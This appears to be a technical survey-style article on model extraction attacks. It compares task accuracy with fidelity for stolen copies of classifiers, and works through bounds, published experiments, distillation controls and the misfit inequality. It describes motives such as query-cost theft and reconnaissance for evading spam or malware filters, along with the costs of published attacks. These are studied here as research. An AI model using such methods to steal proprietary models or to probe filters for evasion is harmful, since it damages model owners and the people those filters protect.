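# Task accuracy versus fidelity in model extraction: when a stolen copy should match the truth and when it should match the victim

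## What are accuracy and fidelity in a copied model, and who wants which?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Typically, a company trains a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs or emails into classes, and keeps it on its own servers. Customers send inputs and receive predictions, often for a fee, but never see the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who collects enough predictions can use them to build their own model. Researchers call the original model the victim (or "target" or "oracle") and the copy the substitute (or "surrogate", "clone" or "stolen model").

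A copied model's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the victim, the model it was copied from. The two measures differ because real victims make mistakes. When the victim gets an input wrong, a copy cannot both be right and match the victim. Which measure matters more depends on what the copy is for.

### What a query returns

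The difficulty of copying depends partly on how much each answer contains. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five kinds of output. The barest is the label of the most likely class. An interface may add the model's confidence in that label, or return labels and confidences for the top few classes, or give a probability for every class; a full set of probabilities also goes by the name of soft labels. The richest output on the list is the logits, the raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ that a classifier with $K$ classes computes before it turns them into probabilities by the softmax formula:

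$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label "dog" shows which side of a model's decision boundary a photograph is on. Confidence values, such as 51% dog and 48% wolf, also show how close the photograph is to that boundary. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, and found that all four returned high-precision confidence values along with the label.

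Two families of methods turn such answers into a substitute model. In learning-based extraction, the copyist sends inputs to the victim and trains a new model on the answers. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this as the standard procedure. In equation-solving extraction, the copyist treats each numerical answer as an equation in the victim's unknown parameters and solves for them. Jagielski and colleagues gave the simplest case in the slides for their conference talk. If the victim computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, it returns the first weight when given an input with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else.

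### Three goals, defined

Jagielski and colleagues rank the realistic goals of extraction by how precise a copy each requires. Here, $f(x)$ denotes the probabilities that the victim assigns to the classes on input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ denotes the substitute's probabilities, and $\arg\max$ picks the most probable class.

Task accuracy is the probability that the substitute gives the true label $y$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right]$$

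The distribution $D_A$ represents the task's inputs in their natural proportions, with their true labels. The formula does not include the victim, so a substitute can match or beat the victim's score. Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy the easiest of the goals because the copy need not reproduce the victim's mistakes.

Fidelity is the probability that substitute and victim give the same label:

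$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right]$$

This definition leaves out the true label. Jagielski and colleagues state it more generally, with a function $S$ that can compare the two outputs in any way, such as by checking whether their probabilities are nearly equal, but they use only label agreement in their own work. The distribution $D_F$ is also a choice. It can be the task's ordinary inputs, but an attacker who plans to perturb inputs to fool the victim would care more about perturbed inputs and would measure agreement on those.

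A fidelity score therefore means little until one knows which inputs it refers to. Tramèr and colleagues provide a good example. They extracted a small neural network that they had trained on a public data set of personal records, and with 1,112 queries they obtained a copy that agreed with it on 98.17% of held-out records. On inputs drawn evenly from the whole space of possible feature values, the same copy agreed with the same victim only 94.32% of the time. (With ten times as many queries, both figures passed 99.9%.)

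Functional equivalence is the limiting case, in which $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on all distributions and under all choices of $S$, but it need not have the victim's parameters. In a network built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, one can multiply the weights and bias that feed a unit by a positive number and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's behaviour. Queries alone cannot distinguish such networks, so Jagielski and colleagues set aside exact parameter recovery as unattainable and treat functional equivalence as the hardest goal worth setting.

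For any one input, task accuracy and fidelity allow five outcomes:

| Victim's label | Substitute's label | Adds to task accuracy | Adds to fidelity | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | yes | yes | |
| right | wrong | no | no | |
| wrong | the same wrong label | no | yes | copied error |
| wrong | right | yes | no | corrected error |
| wrong | a different wrong label | no | no | |

Accuracy and fidelity differ only when the substitute copies or corrects one of the victim's errors, so the gap between the two scores cannot exceed the victim's error rate. When the victim is right, matching the victim and matching the truth are the same thing.

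Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and fidelity with a drawing of two classes of points and three lines. The solid blue line is the victim's decision boundary, which separates the points the victim assigns to one class from those it assigns to the other. The victim gets four points wrong, which a blog post about the paper, *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020), identifies as two red crosses and two blue dots. A green line differs from the blue one but leaves every point on the same side, so this substitute has perfect fidelity on these points and copies all four errors. An orange line separates the two classes without a mistake, so this substitute has perfect accuracy and disagrees with the victim only on the four points it corrects.

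The green line also shows how fidelity can fall short of functional equivalence. Since it is a different line from the blue one, there are places in the plane where the two models would disagree, but no data point lies there and a score computed on the points cannot register the difference. (The blog post calls the blue line "the true decision boundary". That means the boundary the victim really has. The boundary that is true to the data is the orange one.)

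### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the choice of goal to the attacker's motive. A thief wants a working model without paying for the training data, engineers and computing time needed to make one, or continuing to pay a service for every query. Someone doing reconnaissance wants to learn about the victim in order to attack it later. That attack might use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, or membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A copy helps with both because its owner can inspect its parameters and experiment on it without querying the victim.

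The earlier paper by Tramèr and colleagues lists the same motives: to avoid query charges, to get at private training data, and to evade a model that screens for spam, malware or network intrusions. The simplest models in their experiments, two-class logistic regressions, took 41 queries on average to extract, and they put the cost on Google's service at under ten cents.

A thief has no use for the victim's mistakes and benefits when the copy corrects them. In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They counted the attack as a success if the copy was more accurate than a model trained directly on the labels of ImageNet, a public image collection. They also recorded how well the copy agreed with the victim, but success did not depend on it.

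An attacker doing reconnaissance needs a copy that reproduces the victim's mistakes, because a copy that corrects them gives false information about the victim. For example, a spammer who tests messages on a copy of a spam filter needs to know which ones the real filter lets through, especially those it should have stopped. If the copy stops those messages, it is more accurate than the real filter, but the spammer won't learn that they would get through. Jagielski and colleagues therefore expect adversarial examples to transfer to the victim more often from a faithful copy, though experiments must settle whether they do.

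Jagielski and Papernot propose pairing accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance, but the definitions don't require this pairing. Tramèr and colleagues list avoiding charges first among the motives for extraction, yet they measured success by agreement with the victim. That measure makes sense for some thieves. Suppose a business replaces a paid service with a copy in a running product. Its staff may have tuned the rest of the product to the victim's behavior, so a changed answer can cause trouble even if it is better. An attacker can also want both accuracy and fidelity, as a rival would who meant to sell the copy and probe the original for weaknesses. Jagielski and colleagues list both goals for their learning-based attack, and they built a hybrid method meant to improve the two together.

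### Where the earlier attacks fall

In the oldest well-known work in this line, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied reconnaissance: how an adversary who wants to get past a classifier could learn enough about it to construct attacks. They tested their algorithms for linear classifiers on spam-filtering data. Jagielski and colleagues classify this work as functional equivalence obtained from labels alone, but its stated aim was a little narrower, since learning "enough to construct attacks" need not require a complete copy.

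Tramèr and colleagues wanted near-total agreement with the victim on whatever inputs were of interest. Their work covers several methods, which Jagielski and colleagues classify differently. The attacks that learn from the victim's answers fall under task accuracy and fidelity, while an attack that recovers decision trees path by path falls under functional equivalence.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) credits Papernot and colleagues (2017) with the first demonstration that an attacker could steal a model, craft adversarial examples on the copy by any method that requires full access, and then use them against the victim. This is a clear case of reconnaissance, but Jagielski and colleagues classify it inconsistently. Their introduction cites it among works that consider accuracy, while their table of earlier attacks gives its goal as fidelity.

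According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences against model stealing, copies of this kind tend to have much lower classification accuracy than other stolen models because their makers only wanted to approximate the victim's decision boundary. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and fidelity are separate goals. The attacks start from a small number of seed images and generate their other queries by altering them, and a shortage of realistic data would lower accuracy whatever the copyist's goal.

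*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy and colleagues, 2019) shifted the emphasis to theft. The attack aims to produce a copy that can compete with the victim at the victim's own task, and Jagielski and colleagues class it under task accuracy alone. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack's goal in much the same way, as a substitute that performs similarly on the service's task.

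### The same words for different things

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Tramèr and colleagues define "extraction accuracy" as one minus the rate of disagreement between copy and victim, which is a measure of fidelity, although their abstract does use "fidelity" for the closeness of the copy. They distinguish this from correctness in a footnote, where they note that a copy may predict the true labels better than the victim does and still match the victim badly.

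Nine years later, both words were still used for the same quantity. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists extraction accuracy and fidelity as separate measures of an attack. It describes extraction accuracy as the copy's ability to mimic the victim's predictions on a test set, and fidelity as the consistency between the copy's and the victim's predictions on identical test samples. These definitions are hard to tell apart. The survey also defines plain "accuracy" as the share of correct predictions, but lists it among general machine-learning measures, separately from those it recommends for extraction.

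Some authors also now use "functionally equivalent" more loosely. Strictly, it means identical output on every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues argue cannot be achieved by training on the victim's answers. Zhao and colleagues apply the phrase to the aim of substitute training in general, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) applies it to Knockoff Nets, an attack that Jagielski and colleagues had placed at the undemanding end of their scale. Other authors don't specify whether they mean accuracy or fidelity. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, the stolen model reaches "similar accuracy and functionality", which could mean either or both.

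A third measure, transferability, has two unrelated meanings. Zhao and colleagues use the term for a copy's ability to do well on related tasks, while Oliynyk and colleagues use it for the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the victim.

An "extraction accuracy" of 95% may mean that the substitute is right 95% of the time, or that it agrees with the victim 95% of the time, however good or bad the victim is. A reader has to find the formula to know which. Oliynyk and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call accuracy and fidelity "unequivocally defined in the literature", although their own formulas match those of Jagielski and colleagues. They reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, found no measure that all of the papers reported, and themselves complain about the lack of unified terminology.

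## How far apart can the two scores be?

On any set of labelled inputs, fidelity minus task accuracy equals the share of copied errors minus the share of corrected errors. To see why, give the share of inputs with each of the five possible outcomes a symbol: $r$ where both models are right, $n$ where only the victim is right (new errors), $c$ for copied errors, $k$ for corrected errors, and $w$ where the two models give different wrong labels. Fidelity $F$ and the substitute's accuracy $A_S$ are then

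$$F = r + c, \qquad A_S = r + k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F - A_S = c - k$$

The identity applies only when both scores are measured on the same inputs, so it can't relate, for example, a fidelity score on random inputs to an accuracy score on real ones.

The victim's accuracy is $A_V = r + n$, and its error rate is $c + k + w = 1 - A_V$. The gap between fidelity and accuracy therefore cannot exceed the victim's error rate. If the victim is right 95% of the time, the two scores differ by at most 5 points. A substitute that is always right agrees with the victim exactly when the victim is right, so its fidelity equals the victim's accuracy, here 95%.

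Even without counting individual errors, one can bound fidelity from the two models' accuracies. At worst the models never err on the same input. Both are then right on a share $A_V + A_S - 1$ of inputs, and there they agree. At the other extreme, if one model is more accurate than the other, there must be inputs that only the better one gets right, and the labels differ on those. Hence

$$A_V + A_S - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |A_V - A_S|$$

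Two models with 95% accuracy can agree on anywhere from 90% to 100% of inputs. At 60% accuracy each, the range is 20% to 100%. If the two accuracies sum to less than 100%, the lower bound is zero.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, derive the same lower bound for the share of inputs that two models both get right. They study quantization, which shrinks a language model by storing its parameters at lower precision, and they warn that accuracy can stay the same even when answers change. In their example, a model scores 75% before and after compression, although 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. They call the changes from wrong to right "spurious progress". Compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so even a corrected error counts as a departure.

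In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) write that high test accuracy can coexist with low agreement when two models generalise differently. The bounds also show that this can happen on a single test set only if the victim is mediocre, because two accurate models can disagree on only a few examples.

### A classifier with one threshold

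Suppose each input is a single number, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true label is "high" above 0 and "low" below it. The victim's threshold is slightly off, at 0.1, so it calls everything between 0 and 0.1 "low". That stretch is a twentieth of the range, which puts the victim's accuracy at 95%. If the substitute's threshold is $t$, its scores are

$$A_S = 1 - \frac{|t|}{2}, \qquad F = 1 - \frac{|t - 0.1|}{2}$$

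| Substitute's threshold $t$ | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 90% |
| 0.1 (the victim's) | 95% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 0 (the truth) | 100% | 95% |
| −0.2 | 90% | 85% |

With the threshold at $t = 0.5$, the substitute copies all the victim's errors and adds new ones between 0.1 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removes the new errors and raises both scores by 20 points. A copyist with a poor substitute can therefore improve both accuracy and fidelity before having to choose between them.

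Accuracy and fidelity start to conflict when the substitute's threshold reaches 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0, the substitute can become more accurate only by correcting some of the victim's errors, and each point of accuracy it gains lowers its fidelity by a point. Once the threshold passes 0, both scores fall because the substitute now makes mistakes on the other side of 0.

In general, the two scores have a limited total:

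$$F + A_S = 1 + A_V - (2n + w)$$

A substitute can raise one score without lowering the other as long as it makes new errors or gives wrong labels that differ from the victim's. Once $n$ and $w$ are both zero, the total is fixed, so any gain in one score lowers the other by the same amount. In the threshold example, $w$ is always zero because there are only two classes. With more classes, a substitute can also correct a wrong label that differs from the victim's, which raises accuracy without changing fidelity.

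### The gap in published experiments

Jagielski and colleagues reported both scores for substitutes of two image classifiers. One victim read house numbers from photographs (the SVHN data set) and was right on 97.36% of test images. The other sorted small pictures into ten classes (CIFAR-10) and was right on 95.75%. The researchers trained some substitutes with fully supervised training, which used only the images the victim had labelled, and others with MixMatch, which also learned from unlabelled images.

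| Data set and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully supervised | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, fully supervised | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

*Each cell gives task accuracy / fidelity, in percent.*

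Accuracy ranges from 53% to 97% across the table, but accuracy and fidelity never differ by more than 0.86 percentage points. Using more queries raised both scores, and so did switching to MixMatch. The weakest substitute had 53.61% fidelity, so it disagreed with its victim on over 46% of images, while the victim was wrong on only 4.25%. On almost all of the images where they disagreed, then, the substitute was wrong and the victim was right, and correcting an error of this kind raises both scores.

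Fidelity is higher than accuracy in every cell, so the substitutes copied more of the victims' errors than they corrected. For MixMatch at 4,000 queries, fidelity exceeds accuracy by 0.54 points on SVHN and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. The SVHN victim misclassified 2.64% of the 26,032 test images, or nearly 690, and the substitute copied about 140 more of these errors than it corrected, which is about 20% of the victim's errors. The CIFAR-10 victim misclassified 4.25% of the 10,000 test images, or 425, and the substitute copied 70 more of these errors than it corrected, or about 16%.

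These percentages are calculated from the published scores, which are medians. Jagielski and colleagues ran each attack five times and took the median over the last 20 saved versions of the substitute in each run. The identity holds exactly for one model or for an average over several, but only roughly for medians.

A net figure of 20% can also result from quite different amounts of copying. On SVHN, the victim's accuracy and the substitute's two scores fit a substitute that copied 20% of the victim's errors, corrected none, and gave a different wrong label on the rest. They also fit one that copied 60% and corrected 40%. On CIFAR-10, the copied share could be anywhere from 16% to 58%.

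With only two classes this uncertainty disappears, because two wrong answers are always the same answer. Then $w = 0$, and the three scores determine the share of copied errors:

$$c = \frac{1 + F - A_V - A_S}{2}$$

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The teacher corresponds to the victim and the student to the substitute. In one experiment, the teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative. It was right on 79.36% of test reviews and its student on 80.35%, a difference of about one point, but the two agreed on only 86.49%. The student therefore copied the teacher's errors on 13.4% of the reviews, corrected them on 7.3%, and made new errors on 6.3%. It repeated about 65% of the teacher's mistakes.

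### Agreement without copying

A high fidelity score is weak evidence of copying. Two accurate models agree on most inputs because both are right, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. By the bounds above, the 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore has higher fidelity to the 95% model than the 55% model does, even though neither was copied from it.

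One remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this to compare the mistakes of humans and image classifiers. If two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ make their errors independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

of inputs. For two models at 95%, this comes to 90.5%. The authors then compute Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

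$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share. Kappa is 0 when the models agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Unlike fidelity, it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model predicts "cat" and the other "lorry".

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when two models' accuracies differ widely, and that it is undefined for two perfect models because the formula divides zero by zero.

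The assumption of independence is a greater problem for detecting copying. Models trained on the same task tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Two unrelated classifiers may both misread a smudged 7 as a 1, and if one of them is the substitute, its answer is counted as a copied error. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-classifying networks agreed with one another well beyond chance, and more than humans agreed with other humans in all three of their experiments. A high kappa therefore doesn't show that one model learned its mistakes from the other.

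A better comparison uses a control model that had no access to the victim. Stanton and colleagues trained one student from a teacher and a second student, by the same procedure, from an unrelated teacher. They then measured how often each student agreed with the first teacher. If both students agree with it equally often, their agreement comes from being good at the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did.

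Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained a control model on the true labels alone. It had the teacher's architecture and starting weights but received the data in a different order. The table compares this control with students that took nine-tenths of their training signal from the teacher and one-tenth from the true labels. Figures are averages over ten runs with one teacher.

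| Task | Control's agreement with the teacher | Student's agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| The same, with a teacher trained on distorted images | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommands) | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| Next character in Shakespeare's text (TinyShakespeare) | 75.4% | 81.8% |

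On house numbers, learning from the teacher added only 0.3 points to an agreement of 95.5%. The largest gain in the table is 6.4 points, on the Shakespeare text. The house-number student had the higher fidelity but learned less from its teacher, so fidelity alone would rank the two students in the wrong order.

The second row also shows that correcting for chance leaves much of the agreement that arises without copying. The TinyImageNet teacher and control were each right about 60.5% of the time, so independent errors would have made both right or both wrong on about 52% of images, but they gave the same label on 84.7%. Kappa is therefore at least 0.68, even though the control had never seen the teacher's answers. Their shared starting weights may explain part of this agreement, and an unrelated model might agree less.

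In a second control, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's output with equal probabilities for every class, which conveyed nothing about the teacher. On images of house numbers, one version of this control agreed with the teacher 95.8% of the time, as often as the real student did. That version was also slightly more accurate than the student, and among accurate models, a small gain in accuracy can slightly increase agreement.

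In Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the classifier trained on Instagram images, the baseline trained directly on ImageNet labels can serve as a similar control. One such network reached a top-five fidelity of 95.11% without using any of the victim's answers. (Top-five scores give credit when the right label is among a model's five most likely.) A network of the same architecture, trained on the victim's answers for the same images, reached 96.24%, so those answers added about one percentage point.

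The SVHN and CIFAR-10 results have no such baseline. On SVHN, MixMatch's fidelity of 97.61% is higher than the victim's accuracy of 97.36%, so the substitute must give the same wrong label as the victim on some inputs. The table doesn't show how many of those errors it would have made anyway.

Splitting the fidelity score makes copying easier to detect. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured agreement separately on inputs that the teacher got right and inputs that it got wrong, and compared both figures with the controls. Overall fidelity is a weighted average of the two:

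$$F = A_V\,F_{\text{right}} + (1 - A_V)\,F_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the victim is right 95% of the time, its mistakes account for only 5% of the inputs on which fidelity is measured. A substitute that copied 20 percentage points more of those mistakes would raise its overall fidelity by only one percentage point, even though the change would matter a great deal to someone looking for the victim's weaknesses.

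### What one fidelity score leaves open

Two substitutes with the same fidelity can also differ from each other. If each matches the victim on 95% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on up to 10%. This follows from the same lower bound, with the victim's labels in place of the true ones.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* tested how much such copies differ in practice. The researchers extracted classifiers trained on census data, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. When the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, fidelity to the victim stayed above 91% for one extraction method and mostly above 85% for the other. With at most 3% of units off, the variant that differed most from the reference copy gave different answers for 8% to 10% of people. Between 20% and 74% of people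 received a different answer from at least one variant.

The second range is less alarming than it sounds, because a person was counted if even one of the 5,000 variants in a batch gave a different result for them. The first range is a better guide to what an attacker with one copy can expect. Still, a fidelity score doesn't show for which people the copy's output differs from the victim's, and the researchers found that measures of fairness between racial groups also varied among the variants.

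### Inputs with no true label

All these limits assume that each input has a true label. A classifier of clothing photographs will assign a class to an image of random pixels, but no class is correct. Task accuracy is meaningless for such an image, and the copy can neither repeat nor correct an error by the victim. Fidelity can still be measured because it compares the copy's output only with the victim's.

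Fidelity can be much lower on inputs that have no correct label. In an experiment with clothing photographs, Jagielski and colleagues report fidelity of 93.4% on the test set and 60.2% on random pixels. The lower bound on agreement does not apply to random pixels because neither model has an accuracy score on them.

Low agreement on such inputs matters most when someone claims that a copy is functionally equivalent to the victim. To test that claim, Oksuz and colleagues recommend also measuring fidelity on points drawn evenly from the whole input space. They give the example of a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of branching questions. A copy of the tree may lack branches that no test record reaches.

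## When does copying the victim more closely raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A perfect copy has exactly the victim's accuracy. If a substitute is less accurate than its victim, copying the victim more closely must sooner or later make it more accurate. If it is more accurate than its victim, closer copying must sooner or later make it less so. In the symbols of the previous section, the victim's accuracy is $r + n$ and the substitute's is $r + k$, so

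$$A_V - A_S = n - k$$

When the victim is more accurate than the substitute, the substitute's new errors ($n$) outnumber the victim's errors that it corrects ($k$). Changing the substitute's answer to the victim's on a randomly chosen disagreement therefore raises its accuracy on average. When the substitute is more accurate, the same change lowers its accuracy on average. All twelve SVHN and CIFAR-10 substitutes in the previous section were less accurate than their victims, and their accuracy and fidelity rose together.

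A substitute can become more accurate than the victim it learned from. One way is for the attacker to add true labels to the training data. But it can sometimes happen without any true labels, because the substitute may be unable to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

### Mixing true labels with the victim's answers

The usual way to learn from both kinds of label, which Stanton and colleagues write out for distillation, is to minimise a weighted sum of two penalties. With weight $\lambda$ on the victim's answers, and leaving out a setting that softens both models' outputs, the sum is

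$$\lambda\,H(v,s) + (1-\lambda)\,H(y,s), \qquad H(q,s) = -\sum_i q_i \log s_i$$

Here $v$ is the victim's class probabilities on an input, $y$ is the true label, and $s$ is the substitute's class probabilities. The cross-entropy $H$ is large when the substitute gives a low probability to a class that has a high probability under the target $q$.

Suppose the attacker has unlimited data and a substitute flexible enough to give any answer on any input. Over many examples, the true labels average out to the true class probabilities $p$. The two penalties then merge into a single cross-entropy with the target $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)p$, and cross-entropy is lowest when the substitute equals its target:

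$$s = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)p$$

The substitute converges to the victim when $\lambda = 1$ and to the true probabilities when $\lambda = 0$. Picking the most probable class from the true probabilities gives the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve.

Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability 0.8 and to class B otherwise, but the victim gives A a probability of only 0.3 and so answers B. The substitute's probability for A is then $0.8 - 0.5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on matching the victim. When $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6, this probability falls below one half and the substitute switches from A to B, copying the victim's error. On inputs like this one, the switch raises fidelity from 0 to 100% and cuts accuracy from 80% to 20%.

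The weight on the victim's answers at which the substitute starts copying an error depends on how confident the victim is. If the victim gives A a probability of only 0.05, the substitute copies the error at any weight above 0.4. If the victim gives A 0.45, the weight must exceed about 0.86. So if an attacker starts with the victim's answers alone and gradually gives true labels more weight, the substitute will correct the victim's least confident mistakes first and its most confident ones last.

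On inputs where the victim and the truth give the highest probability to the same class, their weighted average does too, for any $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore matters only on the victim's errors, which are also the only inputs where accuracy and fidelity conflict. With three or more classes, the average can give the highest probability to a class that is not the top class for either the truth or the victim. If the truth is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and the victim gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), equal weights produce (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the substitute picks the third class.

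Stanton and colleagues found that adding true labels to a student's training tended to lower its fidelity, as the formula predicts.

The formula also implies that, with unlimited data, training on the victim's answers can never produce a more accurate copy than training on true labels. The victim's answers are still useful because real attackers have few or no true labels, and because a full set of probabilities can carry more information than an image's single true label.

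Another experiment by Stanton and colleagues shows how much copying a bad victim can lower accuracy. They trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, and it was 84% to 86% accurate. A student with the same architecture then learned from the network's answers on the full training set of 60,000 images and on a large set of extra characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied more than nine-tenths of the teacher's errors. The researchers had limited the teacher to 200 images because a network trained on the full set with true labels would have been over 99% accurate. The student also saw the full set, but learning from the teacher's labels instead of the true ones lowered its accuracy by about 14 points.

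### Errors that a substitute cannot express

The threshold classifier from the previous section shows how a substitute can be more accurate than the only model it learns from. The victim's threshold was 0.1 instead of 0, which made it wrong on 5% of inputs. With enough queries, a substitute that also consists of one threshold will settle at 0.1 and copy every error.

Suppose a different victim is also wrong on 5% of inputs, but its errors are scattered evenly over the whole range. No single threshold can reproduce them. The threshold that agrees with this victim most often is 0, because moving it in either direction creates far more disagreements than it removes. The substitute therefore has 95% fidelity and 100% accuracy, even though it was trained only on the victim's labels.

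Both victims have the same accuracy, so the outcome depends on whether their errors form a pattern that the substitute can represent. The scattered errors act like random noise for a substitute with one threshold, even if the victim makes the same ones every time. A more flexible substitute could learn them, given enough queries.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. They studied regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, and measured the difference between two models by the average squared difference of their outputs. The misfit is that difference between a student and its teacher. Their theorem is

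$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

It holds under these conditions:

- The student is the model in its class that fits the teacher best under squared loss, over the whole distribution of inputs.
- The student's class is convex, which means that any weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. Linear functions of a fixed set of features satisfy this, but neural networks in general do not.
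- The true function belongs to the student's class.

The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher. Its proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Write $g$ for the truth, $w$ for the teacher and $s$ for the student, and think of each as a point. The student is the point in its class closest to $w$. Because the class is convex and contains $g$, a small step from $s$ towards $g$ stays inside the class, so it cannot lead any closer to $w$. The angle at $s$ between the directions to $g$ and to $w$ must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the other two squares:

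$$\|g-w\|^2 \;\ge\; \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-w\|^2$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the inequality.

Take an example with two inputs, with squared differences summed rather than averaged. Let the correct outputs be (1, 0) and the victim's outputs be (1.3, 0.4), and suppose the substitute can produce only pairs of the form $(a, 0)$. The closest such pair to the victim's outputs is (1.3, 0).

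| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's error | 0.3² + 0.4² | 0.25 |
| Misfit | 0² + 0.4² | 0.16 |
| Substitute's error | 0.3² + 0² | 0.09 |

The substitute copies the victim's full error of 0.3 on the first input because it can represent that error. The victim's error on the second input disappears because the substitute cannot represent it. The substitute's remaining error equals the victim's error minus the misfit.

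The gain can also exceed the misfit. If $a$ cannot be larger than 1.1, the substitute settles at (1.1, 0). Its misfit is 0.20 and its error is 0.01, below the theorem's upper bound of 0.05.

If the substitute can't represent the truth, misfit can indicate a loss of accuracy. A substitute that can produce only pairs of the form $(0, b)$ will choose (0, 0.4). Its misfit is 1.69, and its error of 1.16 is more than four times the victim's. Charikar and colleagues observed this reversal when they made a deep network the teacher and a shallow one the student. The student's misfit then roughly equalled the accuracy it had lost. The reversal also occurred with the shallow network as teacher when they gave both networks very little data for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns general features. The deeper network learned worse features than the shallow one, and it lost accuracy when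 it learned from the shallow one's labels. An attacker therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether misfit will indicate a gain or a loss in accuracy.

When the student did have the better features, the gain closely tracked the misfit, both on artificial data and in predicting properties of molecules such as solubility. This held even when the researchers made the student's class non-convex by adding a nonlinear function to its output. They also proved a second version of the theorem, which allows for limited data and a truth slightly outside the student's class by adding error terms. Those terms can be large. On one molecular data set, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39.

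An attacker can measure misfit from the victim's answers alone. So if the inequality's conditions hold, the attacker can learn that the copy is better than the victim, and by at least how much, without any true labels. But checking that the substitute can represent the truth does require true labels, and the last example shows what happens when it can't.

The theorem also applies only to substitutes that have reached their best fit. It guarantees nothing about a substitute that disagrees with its victim because its owner stopped training early or ran out of queries.

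### What happens with classifiers

The first theorem doesn't cover classifiers, which are the subject of most work on model extraction. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wide family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

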